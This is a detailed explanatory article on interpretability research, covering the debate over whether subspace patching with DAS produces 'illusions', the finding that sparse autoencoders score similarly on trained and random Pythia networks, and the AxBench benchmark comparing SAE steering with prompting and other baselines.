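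Wu and colleagues note in a footnote that the critics' code rescales both parts. They say that rescaling makes the illusion effect even larger, but it makes the effect smaller. They may have put the rescaled vectors into their simplified formula for the first term, which raises that term from 3.2 to 8. But the formula requires the two parts to add up to **v**, and after rescaling they don't.

Rescaling lets the direction [0, 0, 1] pass the test, but it doesn't make the test useful in this network. With only one output, the row space is a single line along [0, 2, 1]. Every direction that can affect the output has a nonzero component along that line, and rescaling these components to length 1 makes them all the same vector, apart from its sign. Patching along that vector copies everything that determines the output, so the result is always 5. Neither paper reports the final column below, but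 it follows from the patching formula they share.

| Direction | Output, whole direction | Output, row-space part at original length | Output, row-space part at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1], faithful | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| [1, 1, 0]/√2, "illusory" | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| [0, 1, 0], dormant | 1 | 4.2 | 5 |

At the original length, the "illusory" direction keeps more of its effect than the faithful one. At length 1, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions, and even the dormant unit passes, although an ordinary patch to it has no effect.

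The problem arises because Wu and colleagues treat the three hidden units as one component. They had good reason to, since Makelov and colleagues describe the hidden layer that way in the conference version. But in GPT-2 the real signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so a closer analogy would put the first two units in the MLP and make the third the bypass. The MLP's output weights are then [0, 2], so its row space is the second unit's axis. The row-space part of [1, 1]/√2 is [0, 1]/√2. The second unit is zero on both inputs, so patching along that part has no effect, whatever its length, and the test correctly flags the direction. The bypass has no null space, so the faithful direction passes.

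The counterexample therefore doesn't undermine the test as the critics ran it on GPT-2's MLP. Rescaling also favored the learned direction, because its row-space part had a length of about 0.75 and, left unscaled, would have had only 0.75², or about 56%, of the rescaled effect on the layer's output. Even with rescaling, the test removed most of the direction's effect. But the calculation also confirms that the test's result can depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between components.

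### Discovery or illusion?

Wu and colleagues generalize from their example. The inputs a network can receive produce only some of the activations possible in principle. In the toy network, these activations form the line (x, 0, x). Nothing forces such activations to be perpendicular to the null space of the next step, and in a real network they almost never will be. The activations from two inputs will therefore nearly always differ partly along directions that later layers ignore. If that is enough for an illusion, then illusions are everywhere, including in ordinary patches of single neurons.

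This is true, but Makelov and colleagues call a direction illusory only if its effect depends on its null-space part. For example, patching along the residual-stream direction that they calculated without DAS reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, and removing the direction's null-space part only lowered this to 106.5%. So their test can accept a direction that isn't perfectly perpendicular to the null space.

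Wu and colleagues also say that interchange interventions stay, by construction, within the set of activations that inputs can produce. That is true when researchers replace a whole component, because the new activation comes from a real run, but not when they patch a subspace. In the toy network, patching from 5 into 1 along [1, 1, 0]/√2 produces (3, 2, 1), and patching the third unit produces (1, 0, 5). Neither is on the line (x, 0, x). However, (1, 0, 5) differs from the normal activation (5, 0, 5) only in the disconnected unit, which doesn't affect the output. In (3, 2, 1), the dormant unit also has an abnormal value, and the output depends on that unit.

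The deeper disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that the toy network can also be read as x − x + x, where two of the signals normally cancel. Patching one of the cancelling copies gives x′ − x + x = x′, so on this reading the patch works because it changes a real copy. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, a simpler algorithm correctly describes a network if the two respond alike to a chosen set of interventions, so the same network can have several correct descriptions.

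They accept that more interventions can distinguish two descriptions. For example, patching the other cancelling copy gives x − x′ + x. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the output is −3. A researcher who expected a single copy of the input would not predict this. But they think complex models will probably still have several distinct and fully correct descriptions.

Makelov and colleagues conceded that it is hard to define a "true" explanation. Their best reason for rejecting the cancelling reading in GPT-2 is their experiment with a random MLP, which Wu and colleagues don't discuss. A direction that DAS can find in a random layer may well be a fact about the network's geometry, as Wu and colleagues say, but it reveals little about what the layer learned in training, which is usually what researchers want to know.

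### A failed search?

The learned direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP had an interchange accuracy of 4.2%. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They compare it with GPT-2's 91.6% accuracy on the task and with the interchange accuracies of about 85% in their earlier work on Alpaca, even on inputs unlike the training data. In their view, DAS was not misleading here, because interchange accuracy, its usual measure, made the failure clear.

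That is a good defence of DAS as its inventors use it. But 91.6% is the wrong comparison for one component, because in the critics' experiments even replacing the whole residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer in only 54.8% of cases.

The reply's experiments also show that a head can contribute even if it scores low on its own. Wu and colleagues trained a separate DAS direction on each of the 12 attention heads in layer 8, and every head scored 0%. Yet Kevin Wang's team had identified two of them, heads 6 and 10, as among those that write the name-order signal. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on the heads together, leaving out one at a time, the score dropped most without head 6 or head 10. Heads 6 and 10 together still scored below 20%.

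They conclude that the heads share the information, which is reasonable. But this means that a head can be important even when the figure for it is 0%, so a figure of 4% for an MLP doesn't show that the MLP is unimportant. Researchers need other evidence to interpret either figure. They got it for the heads by leaving some out, and for the MLP from the null-space test and the random MLP.

Wu and colleagues also object to the percentage fall in the logit difference, the measure that made the MLP direction look important. In their example, the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505, and the patch lowers it to 0.5025. The logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model was almost undecided to begin with and its answer stays the same.

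The example is mathematically correct but unlike GPT-2 on this task. The average logit difference was about 3.3, so the model favoured the correct name over the repeated one by roughly 27 to 1. A fall of 46.7% leaves a difference of about 1.8, or odds of roughly 6 to 1. That is a large change in confidence, even if the answer rarely changes. Interchange accuracy counts only cases where the difference crosses zero, so it can miss the effect of a component that is one of several contributors. The logit measure picks up such effects but is poorly suited to showing that a component controls the answer. Reporting both, as Makelov and colleagues did, seems the right choice, and Wu and colleagues say they welcome other measures, including ones based on logits.

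Wu and colleagues also object to the critics' plots of how strongly name order affects activations along each part of the MLP direction, arguing that correlations like this can't support strong causal claims. They cite a 2023 study, led by Huang, of neurons in GPT-2 XL whose activity closely tracked a concept but had little or no effect on predictions involving it. The advice is sound, but the objection is odd here because a direction that tracks a concept without affecting the output is half of what Makelov and colleagues mean by an illusion. They also patched along each part separately, so they didn't rely on the plots alone.

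### One direction for one pair of facts

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design.

First, the hypothesis being tested is almost trivial. DAS is meant to find where a network represents a variable in some algorithm. With one pair of facts, the only algorithm being tested is "return the other prompt's answer". Many directions could satisfy that requirement, and finding one would not explain how the model recalls where landmarks are.

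Second, DAS learns parameters, so it can overfit. Researchers should train it on many examples and test it on different ones. A direction that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would probably not be useful for another landmark. If it did work for landmarks outside the training data, that would be evidence of a more interesting variable.

This makes the experiment a weaker warning about careful uses of DAS, and Makelov and colleagues partly concede the point in their remark about overfitting. But overfitting can't explain the GPT-2 Small result, which held on unseen sentences. In another check, they trained DAS on sentences with only two names. As they expected, it did much better on its training sentences than on new ones. They had thought it might also find strong directions in every layer, but it didn't.

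The objection also does not affect what the experiment suggests about editing facts. ROME changes one fact at a time too, so a direction that works for only one pair is the relevant comparison.

### The reply's experiments

Wu and colleagues also repeated the name-order experiment, using the critics' published data scripts. They trained each DAS direction on 200 pairs of sentences and tested it on an unseen template, which took less than a minute per direction on one graphics card. They did this at seven kinds of location throughout the model. These are the main results for layer 8, at the last token:

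| Location | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | 11% |
| Combined output of the attention heads | 48% |
| MLP input | 0% |
| MLP neurons | 4% |
| MLP output | 0% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | about 70% |

The figures for the MLP neurons and for the residual stream leaving the layer closely match the critics' 4.2% and 74.8%. Both teams conclude that attention heads write the name-order signal and that the MLP isn't part of the normal mechanism. Wu and colleagues also used Boundless DAS, the version that learns how many dimensions to patch. It reached 61% in the residual stream leaving layer 8 and at most 1% among the MLP neurons of any layer.

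The experiments also support the claim that DAS can find real structure. It located the signal in the same layers as Wang's team had, without using their map of the attention heads. It also identified the same strongest name-copying head in layer 9, although Wu and colleagues needed up to 11 of that layer's heads to get close to the highest score. This suggests that the mechanism is more distributed than a short list of heads implies.

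DAS also scored 0% at the MLP's input and output. A patch at the input can affect the answer only through the MLP, and a patch at the output can transfer only differences that the layer writes. DAS did better than zero only at the neurons between them, where a patch can draw on the null space. This is what one would expect if the critics were right. The evidence is weak, because 4% is a small effect and Wu and colleagues didn't report logit differences at these locations, but the replication fits the critique at least as well as it fits the reply.

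### Shared authors and changed wording

The two groups overlapped. Geiger co-wrote both the conference version of the critique, which has "illusion" in its title, and the reply, which rejects that word. In the critique's preprint, Makelov and colleagues credited him with helping to write parts of the paper and with pushing back on its framing. They also thanked Christopher Potts, another author of both the DAS paper and the reply. Wu and colleagues thanked Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft of the reply. They called the critique "extremely valuable" and said it had helped them understand DAS better.

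Makelov and colleagues worded the main claim of their critique differently across its versions. Their NeurIPS 2023 abstract is close to that of the November 2023 preprint. Both say that subspace interventions aim to change a model's behaviour and to attribute that behaviour to particular features, and that these two aims "diverge". The published ICLR abstract claims more narrowly that "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions can produce illusions. Makelov and colleagues also promise evidence in the preprint that the problem is prevalent in practice, whereas in the ICLR abstract they say they will argue that it ought to be.

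These changes shift some of the blame from the method to how researchers use it. It is unclear whether Geiger prompted them, because the order of the versions is uncertain. Another listing of the ICLR abstract already has "naïve approaches", but it refers to the location of "the ground truth feature", where the published paper and the preprint say only "a feature". That listing may preserve the text submitted to the conference, in which case the narrower claim is older than the preprint. The central finding didn't change. The preprint and the ICLR version both describe the dormant pathway and say that subspace patching isn't intrinsically unfit for interpretability.

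Nanda and Geiger continued to collaborate after the disagreement, and both co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems in the field. Wu, Geiger, Huang, Arora and Potts later criticized a popular method themselves when they compared sparse autoencoders with simple baselines in *AxBench*.

### Later work on subspace interventions

Later research has taken up two questions the exchange left open. One is whether it matters if a patch creates activations the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, published in late 2025, reports that common intervention methods often create such activations. It distinguishes harmless changes, along directions that don't affect behaviour, from harmful ones that activate hidden pathways. It also proposes an extra training objective that keeps patched activations closer to normal ones.

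This distinction matches the toy network, where (1, 0, 5) is abnormal but harmless and (3, 2, 1) is not. It supports Makelov and colleagues on the main point, because dormant pathways are a real danger and the change in output alone can't reveal them. It also supports part of the reply, because an unusual activation isn't enough to discredit a patch.

The other question is how much a high interchange accuracy proves. Wu and colleagues wrote that at 100%, the proposed algorithm is a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions tested. DAS matches a network to an algorithm using a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the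 map can be arbitrarily complex.

Intuitively, a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. If the network's activations still distinguish one input from another, the map can recover the input, calculate whatever the algorithm requires, and choose an activation that produces the desired output. Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. On the same indirect-object task, their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task.

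This result counts against treating interchange accuracy as sufficient evidence, so it supports the critics' call for further checks. It also weakens the suggestion that the MLP direction's low score was the main problem, because a perfect score can be just as uninformative. But Sutter and colleagues note that the problem in their proof doesn't arise if the maps are linear, as they are in DAS. The result therefore doesn't directly vindicate the critique, and it gives defenders of DAS a reason to keep the maps linear.

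The restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, so a linear method could miss information stored in another way. The restriction also doesn't remove every risk, because Makelov and colleagues' misleading directions were linear, including the one in the random MLP.

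## January 2025: sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

An SAE learns from activations, which depend on both the text and the network that processes it. Text has its own patterns, such as recurring words, numbers in street addresses, and passages in Spanish. A latent that responds to one of these patterns may reveal something the network learned, or it may show only that the pattern was in the text and remained detectable after a few matrix multiplications. In January 2025, four researchers at the University of Bristol tried to tell these cases apart by training SAEs on networks with random weights. They found that the usual automated scores were about as good for these networks as for trained ones.

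### Anthropic's control in 2023

Bricken and colleagues had worried about the same thing when they trained their first SAEs. As a control, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would produce.

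In the paper's appendix, human raters scored the trained model higher, partly because of the rubric. Three of its 14 points were for whether a latent's effect on the output fitted the interpretation, and latents from a shuffled model score zero on that criterion. On the automated score, however, the median latent from the shuffled model did better than the median latent from the trained one.

Single-token latents explain most of this. Bricken and colleagues classified a latent as single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from its strongest range. The shuffled model had more of these latents, and they fired more consistently on the same token even when only weakly active. A language model can easily describe a latent that fires on "nature" and predict where it will fire, so these latents scored very well. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored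 higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as ordinary polysemantic neurons.

The team also checked whether Claude could use a latent's description to pick out the tokens that the latent made more likely, where guessing would be right half the time. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50% for the shuffled model's latents. This is better evidence that latents reflect the model, because an SAE trains only on activations, without information about how the rest of the model uses them. So if a latent's effect on the output also makes sense, the model must be responsible.

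Anthropic had already found that automated scores could be higher for a network that had learned nothing than for a trained one, but the finding was in an appendix and concerned one very small model.

### The Bristol experiment

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on a much larger scale. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The team knew the method well, since three of the four had co-written a paper on a new type of SAE a few months earlier. They compared five versions of each model:

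- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Fully random:** random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix.
- **Random except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores.
- **Step 0:** the model as it was before its first training step, which Pythia's developers also released.
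- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random vector in place of each input token, so that the same word has a different vector every time it appears.

The noise control shows how latents score when they have nothing to do with the text. Without it, a high score for a random network might just mean that the scoring method gives everything a high score.

The team trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens for each. Each SAE had 64 latents for every number in the activation, with 32 latents active at a time. The team covered every layer in the smallest models and every fourth layer in the largest. On Pythia-160M, they varied the number of latents and how many could be active, and got similar results. The final experiments took about 435 hours on a single data-centre graphics card, which a university group could afford. No company had published this control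 at the same scale.

### How fuzzing works

Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. They used a method called fuzzing, which Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to predicting a latent's activity token by token:

1. A language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, writes an explanation of the latent from sample passages.
2. The researchers take other passages and put special characters around some of the tokens. In some passages these are tokens on which the latent was active, and in others they aren't.
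3. The language model receives the explanation and judges which passages have the right tokens marked.
4. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

By this measure, trained and random networks were far more alike than either was to the noise control, which scored at about the level of chance. The paper's averages for Pythia-6.9B appear only in graphs, but an appendix gives exact scores for two randomly chosen latents per layer. These are the scores for five of the layers:

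| Layer | Trained | Random except embeddings | Noise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.961, 0.970 | 0.803, 0.932 | 0.503, 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.993, 0.841 | 0.620, 0.948 | 0.464, 0.565 |
| 8 | 0.797, 0.962 | 0.833, 0.660 | 0.532, 0.531 |
| 12 | 0.839, 0.967 | 0.917, 0.926 | 0.483, 0.525 |
| 16 | 0.957, 0.867 | 0.969, 0.665 | 0.472, 0.485 |
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The trained network scored higher in this sample, but ten latents are too few to measure the gap. The difference also may not hold in later layers. Heap and colleagues noted that the trained model's scores seemed to fall there, and the six trained latents listed for layers 20 to 28 scored between 0.625 and 0.900.

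By measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, the random networks were again closer to the trained network than to the noise control, which had much less accurate reconstructions. The networks with matched weights resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because weights change in size during training and their procedure copied the trained sizes.

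Researchers often test an SAE by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Results on this test couldn't be meaningfully compared between trained and random networks, because a random network predicts text very badly to begin with. This was the only measure in the study that depended on what the model did with its activations.

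The findings weaken some of the earlier evidence for SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with random directions in the same trained model, which tested whether the SAE had picked good directions but not whether those directions depended on the network's training.

### What the scores reward

The individual latents in the appendix are more informative than the averages. In layer 12 of the random network, one latent fires on the fragment "unted", as in "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". The language model's explanation is about a different fragment, "ol", but it still scored 0.926. Perhaps indicating that the marked text would be a piece of a word was enough for the judge.

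In layer 28 of the trained network, all five examples for one latent contain the company name Procter & Gamble. The explanation describes short fragments of words instead of the name, and it scored only 0.713. A person comparing these two latents would probably find the second more interesting, because it seems to respond to something in the world and not just to a string of letters, but its explanation has the lower fuzzing score.

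Heap and colleagues suspected that random networks had simpler latents, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. They took the passages on which a latent was most active and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t in the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

If all the activation falls on one token, the entropy is zero. It rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

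In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which is what one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. The latent for "record" in layer 16 of the random network had an entropy of 0.001, while the trained network had a latent in that layer for numbers in addresses and similar text, with an entropy of 0.414. (The listed values seem to be on a scale from 0 to 1.)

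Entropy also helps explain the scores in the table. Among the random network's ten latents, the five with the lowest entropy all scored above 0.91, and the other five all scored below 0.84. If we leave out latents with an entropy below 0.15, the trained network's average is 0.89 and the random network's is 0.69. These averages are only suggestive, since they cover five latents from one network and four from the other. But they match what Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model, where the trained network did better once they excluded the single-token latents.

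High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, though. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents fired on unrelated tokens. In layers 20 to 28, the trained latents in the appendix had an average entropy of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the noise control. The fuzzing score separates the two in these layers, averaging 0.75 for the trained latents and staying near chance for the control. Researchers therefore need both measures, because a latent that fires on many different tokens and still has an explanation that predicts its activity is better evidence of learning than a latent that meets only one condition.

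### Why a random network keeps sparse structure

Heap and colleagues considered two explanations for why an SAE finds anything in a random network. The input may already be in superposition, which the network preserves, or the network may make the input look sparser than it is.

The first explanation follows from some simple algebra. Suppose that an activation **x** comes from a list of causes **z**, most of them close to zero at any one time. There are more causes than dimensions, so a matrix D gives each cause its own direction, and there is a little noise **ε**:

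**x** = D**z** + **ε**

Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

W**x** = (WD)**z** + W**ε**

The causes **z** are the same as before. Only their directions have changed, from the columns of D to the columns of WD. An SAE that could recover the causes from **x** therefore has a good chance of recovering them from W**x**, even if W is random. (This isn't guaranteed, since W could squash some directions together.)

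Real networks also have nonlinear steps. To see their effect, Heap and colleagues projected three sparse causes into two dimensions, so that most data points lay along three lines, and passed the points through a random two-layer MLP. The lines were still visible in the output, with fewer points between them than before. This suggested that the random network was sharpening the structure as well as preserving it.

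They tested this more carefully on artificial data whose true causes they knew. As expected, an SAE could reconstruct sparse data with fewer active latents than it needed for Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random MLP, so the MLP produced fairly sparse-looking output whether or not its input was sparse. Word vectors and Pythia's own token embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after a random MLP, although the team used only one random seed for that test.

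Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more, but their noise control seems to favour the first. They expected the control's activations to become easier to reconstruct with depth, as they should if networks readily created sparse structure out of noise. Instead, the reconstruction errors tended to grow. The control used a trained network, though, and a random one might treat noise differently.

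Another, simpler reason is that layers only add to the residual stream, so the vector for the original token stays in the sum. In a random network, the vector for "record" is arbitrary but the same every time the token appears. Pythia-6.9B's SAEs have more than 260,000 latents, and the model's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so the SAEs have plenty of latents to detect individual tokens.

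### The "dead salmon" comparison

The paper spread quickly on social media, where people compared it to the brain scans of a dead fish. In one forum thread, a participant asked how seriously outsiders should take the news, and doubted that so many talented people could have been mistaken. According to the thread, the discussion began with a post on X by David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad.

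The salmon analogy is only partly right. The fish wasn't responding to the pictures, so its apparent brain activity was a statistical error. A random network does respond to its input, and a latent that fires on "record" describes that response correctly. The error comes when a researcher takes a clear explanation and a high score as evidence that the network has learned something. The salmon is a fair warning against that mistake, as is earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, who applied the same randomisation test to saliency maps.

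One participant endorsed a reply by Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's 2024 SAE paper. As quoted in the thread, Gao welcomed sceptical work but blamed the result on how researchers evaluate SAEs. Gao was also willing to bet that, on close inspection, latents from a well-trained SAE would be much worse on a random network than on a real language model.

The paper's examples support Gao's bet. Its first version shows three latents for each of the three kinds of random network, and each of the nine responds to a single token. One fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another fires on "Christian" both in the name Hans Christian Andersen and in a sentence about Christian leaders. One of the three latents shown for the trained network responds to phrases about economic development. Still, nobody had yet done a blind comparison on a larger sample, and Heap and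 colleagues said that judging latents by eye was hard at scale.

Another forum commenter, who had published some early SAE results, gave the most detailed response. They argued that the scores were so similar because single-token latents are the easiest to explain automatically, and quoted Anthropic's 2023 control to show that the idea wasn't new. They also recalled finding a latent that tracked a token's position in the text, and expected that no SAE trained on a random network would have one, but didn't report a test. They still called the paper a valid contribution because it covered many layers and included several new experiments. Others in the thread agreed that the results were sound and that the scoring pipeline accounted for part of them.

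The point about single tokens was correct but wasn't really an objection to the paper. In the first version, Heap and colleagues had measured entropy because they suspected that random networks produced simpler latents, and they had concluded that standard metrics miss how abstract a latent is. The title and abstract gave a different impression. The abstract stated that random and trained networks produce "similarly interpretable SAE latents", but the evidence showed only that the latents had similar scores.

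The point about precedent was fairer. The paper's first version cites Bricken and colleagues for the SAE method but doesn't mention their shuffled model. However, people who cited that control as an answer tended to leave out that its automated scores were less clear. In another forum discussion, one of Anthropic's authors summarised it as showing that latents were much less interpretable after randomisation, and a second commenter added the caveat about automated scores. Anthropic's appendix had anticipated Heap and colleagues' result, so it supports their warning about automated scores at least as much as it supports SAEs.

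The second commenter also suggested testing SAEs by comparing the directions that two of them learn. The commenter reported a similarity above 0.95 for SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points, and recalled a similarity below 0.3 when one of the two models was random. If those figures are right, an SAE does pick up something specific to the trained model. But repeat runs don't always produce similar SAEs. Paulo and Belrose reported in a 2025 paper that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

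A harder problem came up elsewhere on the forum. A language model has to predict text, so it ought to represent much of the text's structure. If an SAE finds a latent for "record" in both a trained and a random network, the trained network might use that information or ignore it, and the latent would look the same either way. A random baseline can show that a latent doesn't require training, but the trained model may still use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the latent and see what happens to the output.

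### The revised paper

By January 2026, Heap and colleagues had revised the paper and retitled it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. This shifted the title's focus from what SAEs can do to what the metrics fail to show. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2026 conference.

The abstract changed in the same way. In 2025, Heap and colleagues wrote that their results held across model sizes and layers. In the 2026 abstract, they limit the claim to "many settings". They call the common metrics useful but insufficient, and conclude that high average scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found features the model learned and uses in its computations. They also recommend that researchers routinely include random baselines and measure how abstract their latents are. Both ideas were already in the first version.

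This amounts to accepting Gao's diagnosis. If the metrics don't distinguish trained networks from random ones, the immediate problem is the metrics, and SAEs might still find learned features that the metrics don't capture. The narrower claim is also more useful to other researchers, because it applies to any method they judge by automated explanations, not only SAEs.

Other changes answer possible objections with new experiments:

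| Objection | Response in the 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Single-token latents are easy to explain | A plot of entropy against score |
| Anthropic had already run this control | A discussion of the 2023 result |
| The SAEs may have had too little training | Runs on a billion tokens, ten times as many as before |
| The result may depend on one scoring method | "Detection" scores, for which the judge decides whether a latent is active anywhere in a passage |
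| The result may depend on chance | Runs with different random seeds |

The extra training matters because Gao's bet was about well-trained SAEs, and 100 million tokens is not much. Anthropic had used 8 billion activations for a far smaller model. The detection scores provide a check on fuzzing, which might have given unusually high scores to single-token latents. Heap and colleagues describe detection scores for three smaller models, with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters, and these were also similar for trained and random networks. The main finding therefore doesn't seem to be an artifact of fuzzing.

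The revisions closely match the forum replies, but the replies may not have prompted them. Reviewers often ask for more seeds and longer training, and the authors had raised the problem of abstractness from the start.

Neither version settles whether SAE latents play a part in what a trained model computes. Bricken and colleagues had argued that the best evidence for this is a latent's effect on the output. A random network can't imitate that evidence because its output makes no sense, so a researcher who insisted on it would not have mistaken a random network for a trained one. But testing effects takes more work than running an automated pipeline over thousands of latents, and many SAE papers relied on the pipeline. The random-network result made that reliance harder to defend. Other researchers later built on the idea of a random baseline, including in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,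 which tests whether SAEs do better than partly random versions of them.

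## 2025 to 2026: the AxBench steering benchmark and the answers to it

The experiments on random networks left open whether latents affect what a trained model does. Steering tests this directly, and it was also the most famous use of SAEs. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in its answers. But researchers had no common test for comparing SAEs with other ways of steering. In January 2025 Wu and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark that made this comparison, and SAEs did badly on it.

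### What AxBench measures

AxBench evaluates methods at two layers in each of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection task tests whether a method can identify texts that contain a given concept. The steering task tests whether it can make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

The 500 concepts come from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. This seems to favor SAEs, because every concept comes with a latent that supposedly represents it. For each concept, a language model writes some texts that contain it and some that don't, and supervised methods learn from these texts. The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means, averages the activations for each group of texts and uses the difference between the two averages as the concept's direction.

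A steering test has four steps:

1. Draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of requests to chatbots.
2. Generate answers while steering towards the concept at several strengths.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.
4. Choose the best strength on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

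In *Steering LLMs?*, a later answer to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples of the scoring. They strengthened an "alcohol" latent and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model correctly replied "Bonsoir", then advised the user to drink responsibly. This reply got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" latent, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing. That reply got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0, because a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

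### Prompting first, sparse autoencoders far behind

These results are averages over both models and all four layers, from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* and the steering leaderboard on the same page. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
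|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | – |

For steering, "prompting" means putting an instruction to include the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, before the user's request. Finetuning came second to prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, the best finetuning method, LoReFT, scored 0.777 at layer 20 and 0.764 at layer 31, while prompting scored above 1.07 at both.

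An answer with no 0 on any of the three ratings scores at least 1. The SAE average of 0.165 therefore means that at least five in six answers got a 0 on at least one rating. By the same arithmetic, at least 44% of the prompted answers had no 0.

Detection is an easier test, since counting words does almost as well as the best methods. The linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly but is the worst steering method in the table.

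### The authors' own method

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, second in the steering column, in the same paper. The method learns one direction per concept from the generated texts, and trains each direction both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. They also released ready-made collections of ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions, meant as replacements for SAEs, with training data for 16,000 concepts. They put the cost of generating data at less than a cent per concept.

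AxBench, which found that SAEs perform poorly, came from researchers who had spent years developing the alternatives. Five of its eight authors had co-written the 2024 defence of DAS, which also learns directions from examples, and seven had co-written the paper that introduced LoReFT.

This is a good reason to check the design, which does help ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 trains on texts written for the same concepts that the benchmark tests, while the SAE gets no such texts and depends on a description that may be wrong. But the authors' interests can't explain the main result, because their own method did much worse than prompting, as they reported in the abstract. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend SAEs, reran the SAE test on 100 random latents with the latents' original descriptions and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's.

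The paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, needs some qualification. For steering, it is clearly true of prompting. Difference-in-means had only a small lead at layer 31 of the larger model, scoring 0.158 to the SAE's 0.140. Probes and principal component analysis, a standard statistical decomposition, steered worse than SAEs on average.

### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

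The main reply to AxBench was that it had steered with the wrong latents. Wu and colleagues had already tried one remedy, using the labelled texts to find the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation. Latents that respond to a concept in the input are mostly different from latents that make the model write about it. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary". When the researchers strengthened it a lot, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", and when it was set to the right strength, the model wrote "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

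They measure the second kind of latent with an output score:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction should promote most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
3. Run it again with the latent strengthened far beyond its normal range.
4. In each run, take the promoted token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, calculate (1 − r/V)p. The output score is the increase from the first run to the second.

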